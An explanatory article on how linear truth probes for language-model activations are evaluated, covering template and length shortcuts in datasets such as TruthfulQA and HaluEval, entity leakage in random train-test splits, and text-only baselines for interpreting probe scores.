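# Template shortcuts, entity leakage and held-out splits in the evaluation of truth probes

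## What a truth probe is and how its score is obtained

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. As it processes the text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't interpret just by looking at them. A truth probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict from these activations whether a statement is true. Researchers build truth probes partly to find out whether a model contains some internal record of what is true, which could differ from its output, and partly to flag false statements. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces probing to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who fitted linear classifiers to the activations of image-recognition networks, and credits Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell with applying it to truthfulness in language models in 2023.

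### From a sentence frame to a score

The procedure starts with statements whose truth nobody disputes. A template is a fixed sentence frame with slots, such as "The city of X is in Y". Each slot takes an entity, meaning a named thing such as a city, a country or a person. The template as a whole states a relation, the kind of fact in question, which here is the location of a city in a country. Two cities and two countries give four statements:

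- The city of Paris is in France. (true)
- The city of Tokyo is in Japan. (true)
- The city of Paris is in Japan. (false)
- The city of Tokyo is in France. (false)

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built a full dataset this way. They took cities of more than half a million people from a geographical database and wrote one true and one false statement about each. They chose the country in each false statement at random, in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that sentences ending in "China" would not be true more often than the rest.

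The labels therefore come from the map, not from the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that the two may differ. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false on the map, but a model may have no stored information that bears on it if its training data included nothing about Bissau.

Next the researcher runs each statement through the model. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct most closely, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. Most probes use the vector at the last token, the full stop, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens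 to later ones. The vector at the full stop can therefore depend on both "Paris" and "France", while the vector at "Paris" cannot depend on "France", which comes later.

Marks and Tegmark also had experimental grounds for that choice. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Then they replaced the activation at one token and one layer with the corresponding activation from a copy of the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Swaps at the city name and at the end of the prompt moved the answer, as expected, but so did swaps at the last word of the statement and its full stop, which suggests that the model gathers information about the whole statement there. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad doubt that one position is enough. "The city of Riga is in Latvia"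 becomes true at the word "Latvia", and the signal is not guaranteed to remain intact until the full stop, so their method uses every token.

Then comes the fit. Write h for the vector. The probe multiplies each of its numbers by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

Training picks the weights w and the constant b so that true statements score high and false ones low. Logistic regression, a standard method, converts the score s into a probability that the statement is true, using the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Marks and Tegmark proposed the simpler mass-mean probe, in which w is the average activation of the true training statements minus that of the false ones. In both methods, w is a direction in the space of activations, and papers often call it a truth direction. More complex classifiers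 are not necessarily more accurate. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four types, and the two most accurate were linear, ahead of a small neural network.

A good result on the training statements means very little, because a linear classifier with more weights than training statements can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. For the city template, Poulis and colleagues had 4,096 weights and only 1,116 training statements. Researchers therefore set some statements aside and score the probe on those. Poulis and colleagues held out 478, and Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80 percent of a dataset and tested on the other 20 percent.

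A probe's performance is usually reported as two numbers, accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of test statements that fall on the correct side of a cut-off, often a score of zero. AUROC, which needs no cut-off, comes from pairing every true test statement with every false one. It is the share of these pairs in which the true statement has the higher score, with a tie counting as half, as in the formula in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026). Chance, the level expected from blind guessing, is 0.5 for AUROC, and also for accuracy if half the statements are true. Suppose two true test statements score 2.1 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.3 and −1.3. With a cut-off of zero, accuracy is 0.75, because the false statement that scores 0.3 is on the wrong side. AUROC is 1, because both true statements score higher than both false ones.

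### Why a high score is ambiguous

Poulis and colleagues found near-perfect AUROC on city statements from layer 4 of 32 onwards. They then gave the same probes negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". For probes from layers 4 to 10, AUROC dropped to about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. The failure disappeared in the middle layers, but a probe that tracked truth could not have failed like that at any layer. More test statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" would not have exposed the failure, however many were added.

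In principle, a probe could be detecting almost anything about a sentence other than its truth. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in the standard kind of transformer, the network design behind current language models, two different texts almost surely produce different last-token vectors. The paper also compares about 5 billion pairs of texts and finds no two with the same vector. The vector over the full stop therefore identifies the entire sentence, including its wording, length and names.

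That theorem does not imply that a linear probe can recover any of this information, since it can be present in a form that no weighted sum recovers. Some of it is still easy to recover. When Marks and Tegmark plotted activations over the last word instead of the full stop, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether or not they were true. In LLaMA-2-7B, their smallest model, statements comparing two numbers clustered by whether they contained the word "eighty". Plausibility is harder to separate from truth because the two are correlated. Across the city statements, the correlation between the label and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text is 0.85.

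The fitting procedure uses only vectors and labels, so it does not favor truth over any of these if they separate the labels equally well. For example, suppose the activations carry truth as a number t and plausibility as a number p, and the probe gives them weights a and c, so its score is at + cp. If t and p are equal for every training statement, the score is (a + c)t, and only the sum a + c affects the fit. A probe with all its weight on plausibility then fits exactly as well as one with all its weight on truth. If t and p are also equal throughout the test set, the two probes get the same test score.

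In real data, truth and other properties, such as probability, match less closely, and the fitted probe tracks some mixture of them. Separating them requires test cases in which they disagree, such as statements that are true but improbable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a case where the probe could have been tracking either truth or the answer that the context prescribed, and validation on more data of the same kind did not reduce the ambiguity. A text-only classifier, which is given the words but not the activations, provides a cruder check. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applied one to four influential probing studies, including one on truth, and found that the input text alone largely explained some of the claims, while others held up.

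### Shortcuts and leakage

Two different faults can inflate a probe's score, and people often run them together.

A shortcut is a feature other than truth that predicts the label in both the training and the test data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned locations. A rule based on location and a rule based on shape score the same when the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures.

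The city template could go wrong in the same way. If every false statement ended in "Japan" and no true one did, the last word would reveal the label in both the training and test data. Testing on cities that were not in the training data would not help, because the false statements about those cities would also end in "Japan".

Leakage is a dependence between training and test items that changes a probe's test score without changing its ability to judge new facts. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reports of leakage affecting 329 papers across 17 scientific fields. In one example, researchers claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but images of the same patients appeared in both the training and test sets.

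City statements are open to the same fault because the dataset has two for each city. A random 80/20 split of individual statements puts the other statement about the same city in the training set for about four in five test statements. Anything the probe has learned about the name "Paris" can then raise or lower the test score, without indicating how the probe would perform on a city outside the dataset. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad prevent part of this problem with a grouped split, which keeps all statements about a given city–country pair, including negations, on the same side.

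Whether an overlap does harm depends on the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test items as leakage unless the claim concerns data with the same dependence, so a probe meant only for a fixed list of cities may fairly meet those cities again. (They also use the word more broadly, to cover features that merely stand in for the outcome. Under the definitions here those are shortcuts.)

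Removing a shortcut requires changing the statements, while stopping entity leakage requires changing how they are split, so one fix cannot replace the other. Moving every Paris statement into the training set stops the leakage, but all the false statements still end in "Japan". Rewriting the false statements with varied countries removes that cue, but Paris still appears on both sides of the split.

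### Two questions, one number

Test scores are often used to judge both whether the model represents truth and whether a particular probe will work on new material. Someone who wants to monitor a model's statements cares mostly about performance on new material. A probe that mixes truth with plausibility may be good enough for that purpose, provided it stays accurate on the statements being monitored. However well it performs, though, such a probe is not enough to support the claim that the model represents truth.

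The obvious way to test a probe on new material is to measure transfer, meaning its performance on a dataset, topic or template absent from its training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* puts transfer ahead of the score on familiar data, citing probes' failures on negated statements. Transfer is also evidence, though weak, of what the model represents. A probe that tracks plausibility will transfer to any topic where the true sentences are also the probable ones. A probe can also fail because its weights don't suit the new material, even though truth remains linearly recoverable from the activations, as happened in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

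Even a perfect score shows only that truth can be read from the activations. The model may not use that information, an old objection to probes that Garg repeats. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations. Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured whether the model then called them true, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means as much confidence as for a statement that really is true. They trained two probes on city statements and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in LLaMA-2-13B the mass-mean direction scored 0.77 on the intervention and the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13. The size of the gap depends on the model, since the corresponding scores in the 70B model were 0.58 and 0.55.

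A probe can also find a direction that affects what the model writes and still be a poor classifier. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed activations along the directions found by several kinds of probe, and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct word than that of a random control word. A probe designed to separate truth from negation scored 0.411, close to the 0.439 of their own method. But it did much worse than their method at sorting statements into true, false and neither, both on the data it was trained for and on other topics.

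## Wording and length that give the label away

In the city dataset, one template produces both the true and the false statements, and only the country differs. Many other datasets take their true text from one source and their false text from another. MedHallu, a collection of medical answers, pairs reference conclusions from an existing set of questions about medical research with false answers written by a language model. The two sources are worded differently, so a classifier can label the answers correctly by recognizing the source, without any medical knowledge.

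The task itself can also tie wording to truth. TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark, asks questions that invite common misconceptions, which are usually assertions that the true answer often denies. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 percent of the true answers open with a negation, against 6 percent of the false ones. Labeling an answer true only when it opens with a negation would correctly classify 25 percent of the true answers and 94 percent of the false ones, for an accuracy of 0.595.

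Length often differs because a correct answer can be a short phrase copied from a document, while an invented one has to be composed. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings. The hallucinated answers, meaning those the filings did not support, averaged 76.5 words, and the faithful ones averaged 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer was 28 words long, and the shortest faithful one was a single word. The share of answers containing a digit differed less, at 71.1 percent of the hallucinated answers and 66.9 percent of the faithful ones.

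Wrong answers can also be longer when nobody has written them deliberately. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined answers that a model had generated in the ordinary way and used another model to judge which were wrong. The wrong ones tended to be longer, and simple length statistics often matched or beat more elaborate hallucination detectors. Someone who only wants to flag that model's errors might reasonably use length, but it would still be a poor guide to whether a given sentence is true.

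A truth probe takes only activations as input, so word count and the word "not" can affect it only if the activations carry them, which they do. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on teaching models to follow length instructions, predicted the length of a response from the activations at its last token, even in early layers. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, traced the word "not" through Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, first carries "not" to the word it negates. Middle layers then carry a representation of the whole negated phrase to the last token, where most truth probes can use it.

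### Six features and no question

To measure how much wording alone reveals, Namjoo and colleagues reduced each answer in the two-choice version of TruthfulQA to six numbers:

- whether it opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negation words it contains
- how often it hedges, with words such as "probably" or "often"
- how many words it has
- the average length of its tokens
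- its type–token ratio, the share of its words that are distinct

The data consisted of 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the six numbers and scored it by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. They grouped the split by question, so both answers to a question were always in the same part.

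This classifier, which was given neither the questions nor any model's activations, reached an accuracy of 0.689 and an AUROC of 0.715. To measure chance performance on this data, Namjoo and colleagues swapped the true and false labels within randomly chosen pairs and reran the procedure many times. AUROC then averaged 0.497, with a standard deviation of 0.017. For a truth probe trained and tested on these answers, 0.715 is therefore a more sensible baseline than 0.5.

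Most of the signal came from negation. AUROC fell to 0.592 without the two negation features, but was 0.707 without the hedging feature and 0.674 without the last three features on the list. Removing one feature at a time would have understated the effect. Dropping only the feature for an opening negation barely changed AUROC, to 0.714, because an answer that opens with "No" also has a higher count of negation words. A few words accounted for much of the effect. "No" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and no false ones. An AUROC of 0.592 is still well above chance, so balancing the negations would not be enough to clean the dataset.

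Namjoo and colleagues add the caveat that a negative answer is often appropriate when a question is about a misconception. If someone asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, "No" is a natural way to begin a correct reply. The pattern is therefore not necessarily a mistake by the benchmark's writers, although Namjoo and colleagues argue that a general test of truth should not reveal so much through wording. A probe that has learned to treat denials as true will still get false denials wrong, however natural the denials in its training data were.

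### Length as the main cue

Length reveals far more about the label in HaluEval QA, a set of 10,000 questions that each come with a correct answer and a hallucinated one. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, and the same six features gave an AUROC of 0.973. When Namjoo and colleagues removed word count, token length and type–token ratio, AUROC dropped to 0.544, so almost none of the score came from negation or hedging. HaluBench has the same problem because it takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA. On those examples, the six features gave an AUROC of 0.971.

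MedHallu is less extreme but harder to repair. The six features reached 0.821 on it, and word count alone reached 0.710. Cutting the answers to equal length would not remove the other differences between the two kinds of author.

The six features scored only 0.578 on FEVER and 0.550 on VitaminC. Both datasets consist of fact-checking claims, which resemble the statements in truth-probe research more than answers to questions do. They could still contain other cues, since the researchers designed the features with TruthfulQA in mind.

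Even where length predicts the label, a detector may not depend on it, which can be checked by comparing only texts of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a detector that reads a model's internal states this way, sorting the outputs by number of characters into four equally large groups. AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 within every group, so the difference between short and long outputs cannot account for most of the detector's performance. Length could still account for some of it, because the groups are wide. The last one runs from 174 to 854 characters, so its false outputs could still be longer than its true ones. Among the longest tenth of outputs, AUROC was lower but less certain, at 0.865 ± 0.080.

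### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg proposes a way to take such cues into account when reading a probe's score. The floor is the score that a text-only classifier reaches with the same training and test data as the probe. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the normalized score U is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

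U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 if the probe matches the text-only classifier, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than the classifier. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 for statements about facts, because someone who knew enough about the world could tell from the statement whether it is true.

For example, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on comparisons between numbers and tested it on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, where its accuracy was 0.97. Garg's text-only classifier, with the same training and test statements, scored 0.49. U is then (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.94. If the text-only classifier had also scored 0.97, U would be 0.

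That example involves transfer, where wording learned from one dataset is often useless on another. The floor can be very different when training and test statements come from the same dataset. Garg computed such floors for the Marks and Tegmark datasets from each statement's single words, pairs of adjacent words, and runs of two to four characters. He tried several kinds of classifier on these features and chose among them with a validation set.

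| Statements | Floor (accuracy) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.46 | 0.40–0.52 |
| Cities and countries, negated | 0.45 | 0.39–0.50 |
| Meanings of Spanish words | 0.65 | 0.52–0.76 |
| Meanings of Spanish words, negated | 0.49 | 0.38–0.62 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 |
| "x is smaller than y" | 0.97 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Two city statements joined by "and" | 0.56 | 0.50–0.62 |
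| Two city statements joined by "or" | 0.53 | 0.48–0.59 |
| Claims about companies | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 |
| Miscellaneous common claims | 0.62 | 0.59–0.65 |
| Miscellaneous recalled facts | 0.53 | 0.52–0.54 |

For most of these datasets, chance is a fair reference point, and wording alone does not explain a probe's score of 0.95 on the city statements. The miscellaneous common claims, which Marks and Tegmark took from earlier work instead of writing from a template, have a modest wording cue. The Spanish statements may have one too, but the interval is too wide to tell how large it is. On the two number datasets, even a nearly perfect probe scores barely higher than the text-only classifier.

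### Why number words are enough

These datasets contain statements like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", which is false. A classifier could score such a statement by giving each number word a weight equal to its value, adding the weights for the first number and subtracting those for the second. The score here is 61 − 74, which is negative. For any statement of this form, the score is positive exactly when the statement is true.

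A linear text-only classifier can get close to this rule. It has to distinguish the second number from the first, which it can do using pairs of adjacent words, since "than seventy" occurs only when the second number is in the seventies. If the classifier gives "seventy" a weight of 70 and "than seventy" a weight of −140, then "seventy" contributes 70 in first place and −70 in second place. The tens words alone settle every comparison between two-digit numbers unless both have the same tens digit. The classifier also has plenty of examples from which to learn suitable weights, because each dataset contains 1,980 statements that reuse the same number words.

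No such weights exist for the city statements. Let f be the weight for a city and g the weight for a country, and take the four statements that pair Paris or Tokyo with France or Japan. To classify them all correctly with a cut-off of zero, the classifier needs f(Paris) + g(France) and f(Tokyo) + g(Japan) to be positive, and f(Paris) + g(Japan) and f(Tokyo) + g(France) to be negative. But the first two sums have the same total as the last two, and that total cannot be both positive and negative. Adding a constant to every score doesn't help, since it changes both totals equally. Whether a city statement is true depends on how the two names match, which a sum of separate weights cannot express. A more flexible classifier could memorize matching pairs, but that would not help with pairs missing from its training data.

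Unlike word count, which is a spurious cue, the number rule is a correct way to tell true statements from false ones within the "larger than" dataset. But a classifier can learn the rule from the labels without using a language model, so a probe's high score on these statements is not evidence that the model had already computed which of them were true.

### When the floor misleads

A text-only classifier sets the floor. If it misses a cue in the wording, the floor is too low, and the accuracy the probe gains from that cue is mistaken for truth detection.

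Garg's own analysis of Othello-GPT shows how much this can matter. Othello-GPT is a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which discs change color when the opponent surrounds them. Researchers had trained probes on its activations to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Garg's classifier reached an accuracy of 0.62 using only the move number and the square's position. It reached 0.80 when he added which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, still without working out any color changes. A linear probe scored 0.74. The same probe on the same model therefore recovers 33 percent of the headroom above the first floor but has a U of −0.30 against the second.

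The six features for TruthfulQA are similarly modest. Namjoo and colleagues say that richer features might reveal more, and cite a result by Nikhil Chandak and colleagues, who fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-4B to choose between TruthfulQA answers without seeing the questions and got 83 percent accuracy. That figure overstates how much the wording reveals, because a language model can also use factual knowledge. It may classify "You grow watermelons in your stomach" as false without the question or any clue from the style. A text-only classifier can therefore miss cues because it is too weak, or overstate them because it uses factual knowledge.

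One partial remedy is to run several text-only classifiers and compare the probe with the strongest. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used four such classifiers to test probes that predict whether a model is about to answer a question correctly. This task differs from judging statements, but the same problem arises because a question's wording can reveal how hard it is. The most lenient of the four classifiers also received a label for the question's expected difficulty. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the best classifier by only 2.4 percentage points, less than the variation between test folds. Kazei also notes that picking the best of 29 layers gives the probe a slight advantage. On Llama 3.2 3B, with two other sets of questions, the margin was 21 to 25 points, so the small margin on Qwen is not a general rule.

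Setting the ceiling to 1 can only lower a positive U, while a floor that is too low raises it, so Garg treats these values as approximate. U is also unstable when the floor is close to the ceiling, because a difference of one or two points is a large share of the small gap between them. In such cases it is better to compare the raw scores.

A high floor shows that the wording would suffice for the score, but the probe may have relied on something else. Garg compared text-only classifiers with probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes' accuracies were between 0.94 and 0.98, and the classifiers' were between 0.92 and 0.98. Since language models had written the conversations to display these attributes, both methods could succeed easily. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish that the model represents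 its users' attributes nor rule it out. When Garg trained the classifiers on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested them on ones by Llama-2-Chat, their accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, which shows that some of their success came from the habits of the model that had written the conversations.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) tested more directly whether probes rely on wording, using 220 user requests whose wording was misleading. Its probes on Llama 3.1 8B, which predict which capabilities a request calls for, were right 79 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for two text-only classifiers. The probes must have used something those classifiers missed, though the classifiers' accuracy also shows that the "misleading" wording still contained a good deal of useful information.

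### Deleting or reversing the cue

A floor measures how well the cue alone predicts the label. The reverse test is to delete the cue from the text and score the same probe again. *The Illusion of Intent* applied this test to probes for malicious intent in requests to AI agents. AUROC was 1.0 on the full text and fell below 0.10 when the most predictive words were deleted.

The fall shows that the probes depended heavily on those words, but it is larger than that dependence alone would explain. If a probe only counted certain words, deleting them all would leave it with no basis for ranking, and AUROC should be near 0.5. Instead, the ranking reversed almost completely, so something in the edited text must have pushed the scores the wrong way. The editing itself may have done this, for instance by leaving gaps mainly in the malicious requests. A deletion test is more convincing when the researchers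 also delete a similar number of unimportant words, to see how much damage comes from editing alone.

Deletion has a more basic limitation for truth probes because the cue may be part of what makes the statement true. Removing "not" from "The city of Paris is not in Japan" makes it false, and removing the number words from "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" leaves no claim at all. Deletion is suitable for hedges and padding, but negation requires new statements in which the cue doesn't predict the truth.

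Namjoo and colleagues used 131 new pairs of answers about misconceptions, written by a language model. The false answers were made to look like typical true ones from TruthfulQA, with an opening negation, a hedge and extra length. The true answers were short, plain assertions. In the pair about juice cleanses, the true answer is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets", and the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". The six-feature classifier, trained on TruthfulQA, chose the wrong answer in every pair.

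The researchers then tested nine linear classifiers trained on TruthfulQA answers, using vectors from pretrained models. Five did worse than chance on the reversed pairs. The classifier for Llama-3.2-3B got 27 percent of them right, compared with 63 percent on 131 pairs of ordinary factual answers. After the researchers removed the most revealing TruthfulQA pairs from its training data, it got 45 percent right on the reversed pairs. Training on a random subset of the same size brought no improvement, so the gain did not come from having less data.

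This is good evidence that linear classifiers on a language model's activations pick up these cues when the training data contains them. It is weaker evidence of how far a well-built truth probe would rely on them. For the language models, Namjoo and colleagues averaged the final layer's activations over all tokens, instead of taking a middle layer's activations at the last token, and none of the nine classifiers got more than 68 percent right even on the ordinary answers. The classifiers had little information about truth to use, which probably made them rely more on style. The reversed false answers are also contorted, and an automatic check flagged 40 of them as possibly making a slightly different claim from their plain versions. The researchers checked every label against written sources, but some of the drop may still be due to the odd phrasing.

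## Entities seen in training: memorised names and overlapping splits

Cues in wording and length can help a probe with statements about anything, but a memorized association between "Paris" and the label "true" affects its test score only if Paris also appears in the test set. When researchers split individual statements at random, most names appear in both the training and test sets. This overlap should lower scores on some of the standard datasets, although the usual worry is that it inflates them.

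### How a linear probe can store names

A probe can memorise names if activations differ from name to name and the probe has enough weights to use the differences. The plots in which statements ending in "China" clustered together suggest that a name can strongly affect an activation. Counting the probe's weights shows whether it has enough.

Suppose that mentioning city number i adds a vector eᵢ to the activation. To give every city its own offset cᵢ, an amount that raises or lowers the score of any statement about it, the probe needs weights w such that

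w·eᵢ = cᵢ for every city i

This gives one equation per city, with one unknown per dimension of the activation. If no city's vector is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for any offsets. That condition can hold as long as the cities don't outnumber the dimensions. The city dataset has about 1,500 statements, so about 750 cities, and LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, far more than the number of cities and countries combined.

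A probe that has room for offsets won't necessarily learn them in training. Each city has one true and one false statement. If both are in the training set, an offset for the city shifts both scores equally, which helps with one statement and hurts with the other. If only one is, an offset towards its label improves the fit. A random 80/20 split puts both statements in training for about 64 percent of cities, one for 32 percent, and neither for 4 percent. Offsets therefore improve the training fit most for cities that have one statement in training and the other, with the opposite label, in the test set.

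A strong truth signal in the activations leaves little error for these offsets to reduce. They should matter most where the signal is weak, as in early layers or for facts that the model doesn't know.

Memorizing individual training items does not by itself change a test score. As a control, *To See or To Please* (2026) assigned random labels, half 0 and half 1, to 1,000 activation vectors for each of three models that take both images and text, then ran five-fold cross-validation. Accuracy averaged between 0.478 and 0.486, and no layer of any model exceeded 0.53. The vectors had first been compressed to 128 numbers, which also limited how much the probe could memorize. The random labels left no connection between training and test labels, but a name that recurs in both sets can provide one.

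### When a remembered name helps and when it hurts

Suppose a probe does not detect truth at all. It stores only whether the training statements about each name were mostly true or mostly false, gives every test statement about that name the majority label, and picks a label at random if there was a tie. If the dataset has ten statements about one name and the researcher holds out two at random, there are 45 equally likely pairs.

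| Held-out statements | 8 true, 2 false: probability | Accuracy | 5 true, 5 false: probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two true | 28/45 | 1 | 10/45 | 0 |
| One true, one false | 16/45 | 0.5 | 25/45 | 0.5 |
| Two false | 1/45 | 0 | 10/45 | 0 |
| Expected accuracy | | 0.80 | | 0.28 |

If a name has eight true statements and two false ones, the majority left after holding out two is always "true", so the probe's expected accuracy is the share of true statements about that name, 0.80. If the name has five of each, holding out two true statements leaves three true and five false, so the probe predicts "false" and gets both wrong. It also gets both wrong when two false statements are held out, because the remaining majority is then "true". Holding out one of each leaves a tie, so the probe guesses and gets half right on average. Expected accuracy across these cases is about 0.28.

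The city dataset is the extreme case. Each city has two statements with opposite labels, so when the split separates them, a probe that relies on its memory of the city has an accuracy of 0 on the test statement. In a random 80/20 split, about a fifth of the test statements have their partner in the test set too. The probe has no memory of those cities and guesses, so its expected accuracy over the whole test set is about 0.10.

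The drop occurs because each name has a fixed number of true statements, so a surplus of them in the training set leaves a shortage in the test set. The effect shrinks as the number of statements per name increases. With 100 statements about a name, half of them true, and 20 held out, expected accuracy is about 0.42.

A probe can therefore score far below chance without having learned either truth or its inverse. Reversing its answers would raise its accuracy on the separated city pairs from 0 to 1, but the reversed probe would still perform at chance on cities outside the dataset.

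### Below chance on a scrambled network

Samuel Marks, one of the two researchers behind the city dataset, encountered this effect in a control experiment in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024), a forum post mainly about another question. He trained probes on LLaMA-2-13B and on a "reset" copy whose weights he had shuffled within each parameter. Shuffling destroys what the network learned, presumably including which cities are in which countries, but different names still produce different activations. Some probes on the reset copy scored below 50 percent.

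A commenter asked how that was possible, since a probe that finds no signal should predict the more common label. Marks replied that there were 1,500 city statements and 1,500 negated ones, and that he had trained ordinary logistic regression on 80 percent of each set (2,400 statements in total) and tested it on the other 600.

Marks suggested that the probe had learned to rely on individual words. If most of the training statements containing "India" happened to be true, the probe might learn to classify such statements as true. But "India" is uncorrelated with truth in the full dataset, so most of the India statements left for testing must be false. This is the five-and-five case from the table. The balance in his data was exact because each city statement came with a negation that named the same country and had the opposite label. Marks concluded that his training and test sets came from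 the same distribution but were not independent, and added that he saw people split small datasets this way all the time.

The explanation is consistent with the arithmetic. A direct test would be to keep each name in either the training set or the test set, but not both, and see whether accuracy returned to 50 percent. Marks instead reran the probes on 10,000 new inputs, each a passage of generated text followed by a few randomly chosen tokens, to check that a larger dataset would not produce such low scores. The new inputs also lacked the matched statements about the same cities, so the rerun cannot separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of pairing.

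A commenter proposed another fix: drawing both the training and the test set with replacement from the full dataset, for example 500 training and 100 test statements from each of the two sets. The draws are then independent, so a surplus of true India statements in training no longer implies a shortage in the test set. However, some statements appear in both training and test. With 500 draws from 1,500 statements, each statement has about a 28 percent chance of being in the training set. A probe that memorized individual statements and guessed at the rest would score about 0.64. The commenter thought this much leakage acceptable, but it replaces a bias against the probe with a bias in its favor.

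The same fault can occur in a network whose weights are intact. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect whether a passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, rather than whether it was true. The training examples came in nearly identical pairs, one with a conflict and one without. When Yen split the 852 activations at random, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56. The 0.56 suggests that layer 8 held little real signal, so under the random split the probe mostly matched test examples to memorized near-copies with the opposite label. At layer 20, accuracy with the pairs kept together averaged 0.88.

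Memorized city names therefore cannot explain near-perfect scores on a random split of the city template. A probe that relied on them would score well below chance, so the overlap, if anything, lowers those scores. The text-only floors that Garg found for the city statements and their negations are slightly below chance, as expected from the pairing, although both intervals include 0.50.

This reassurance applies only where each name appears equally often in true and false statements. When Marks and Tegmark adapted a collection of miscellaneous common claims, they removed true statements until half of the whole set was true, but this doesn't ensure balance within each subject. If most of the statements about platypuses are true, a probe can do better on the held-out ones by associating "platypus" with true statements.

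### Lexical memorization in word-relation classifiers

Researchers studying word meaning had found the problem a decade earlier, with common nouns instead of names. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) studied classifiers that decide whether one word implies another, as "cat" implies "animal". The classifiers' input was a vector for each word, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. If many training pairs with "animal" in second place are positive, a classifier can learn to accept any word paired with "animal". Levy and colleagues called this lexical memorization.

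To measure it, they trained classifiers on random splits of five datasets, giving them only the identity of the second word in each pair. They scored the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive pairs found with the share of positive predictions that are right. On the largest dataset, BLESS, the classifiers scored 0.960 from word identity alone, and adding the word vectors did not improve the score. On the other four, adding the vectors raised F1 by between 0.068 and 0.164.

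They then divided the vocabulary so that no word appeared in both training and test pairs. The best score on BLESS fell to 0.665. Memorization probably explains much of the drop, but the new split also discarded about half of each dataset, leaving less training data.

New words did not make the classifiers learn the relation. In four of the five datasets, a classifier that saw only the second word's vector came within five points of the best one. The researchers built mismatched pairs such as (banana, animal) by recombining words from correct test pairs. Across all setups, the classifiers accepted mismatched pairs about 0.935 times as often as correct ones. They had mostly learned to recognize category words, whether or not the first word belonged to the category. *HyperLex* (2016) reports a similar failure, in which models that grade how strongly one word is a type of another gave high scores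 to (plant, animal).

*Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) points out that when validation data shares words with training data, tuning favors the settings under which the model memorizes best. Truth-probe researchers often use validation data to choose a layer. If some names appear mostly with one label, and the same names are in both splits, researchers could choose a layer where names are easy to read instead of one where truth is.

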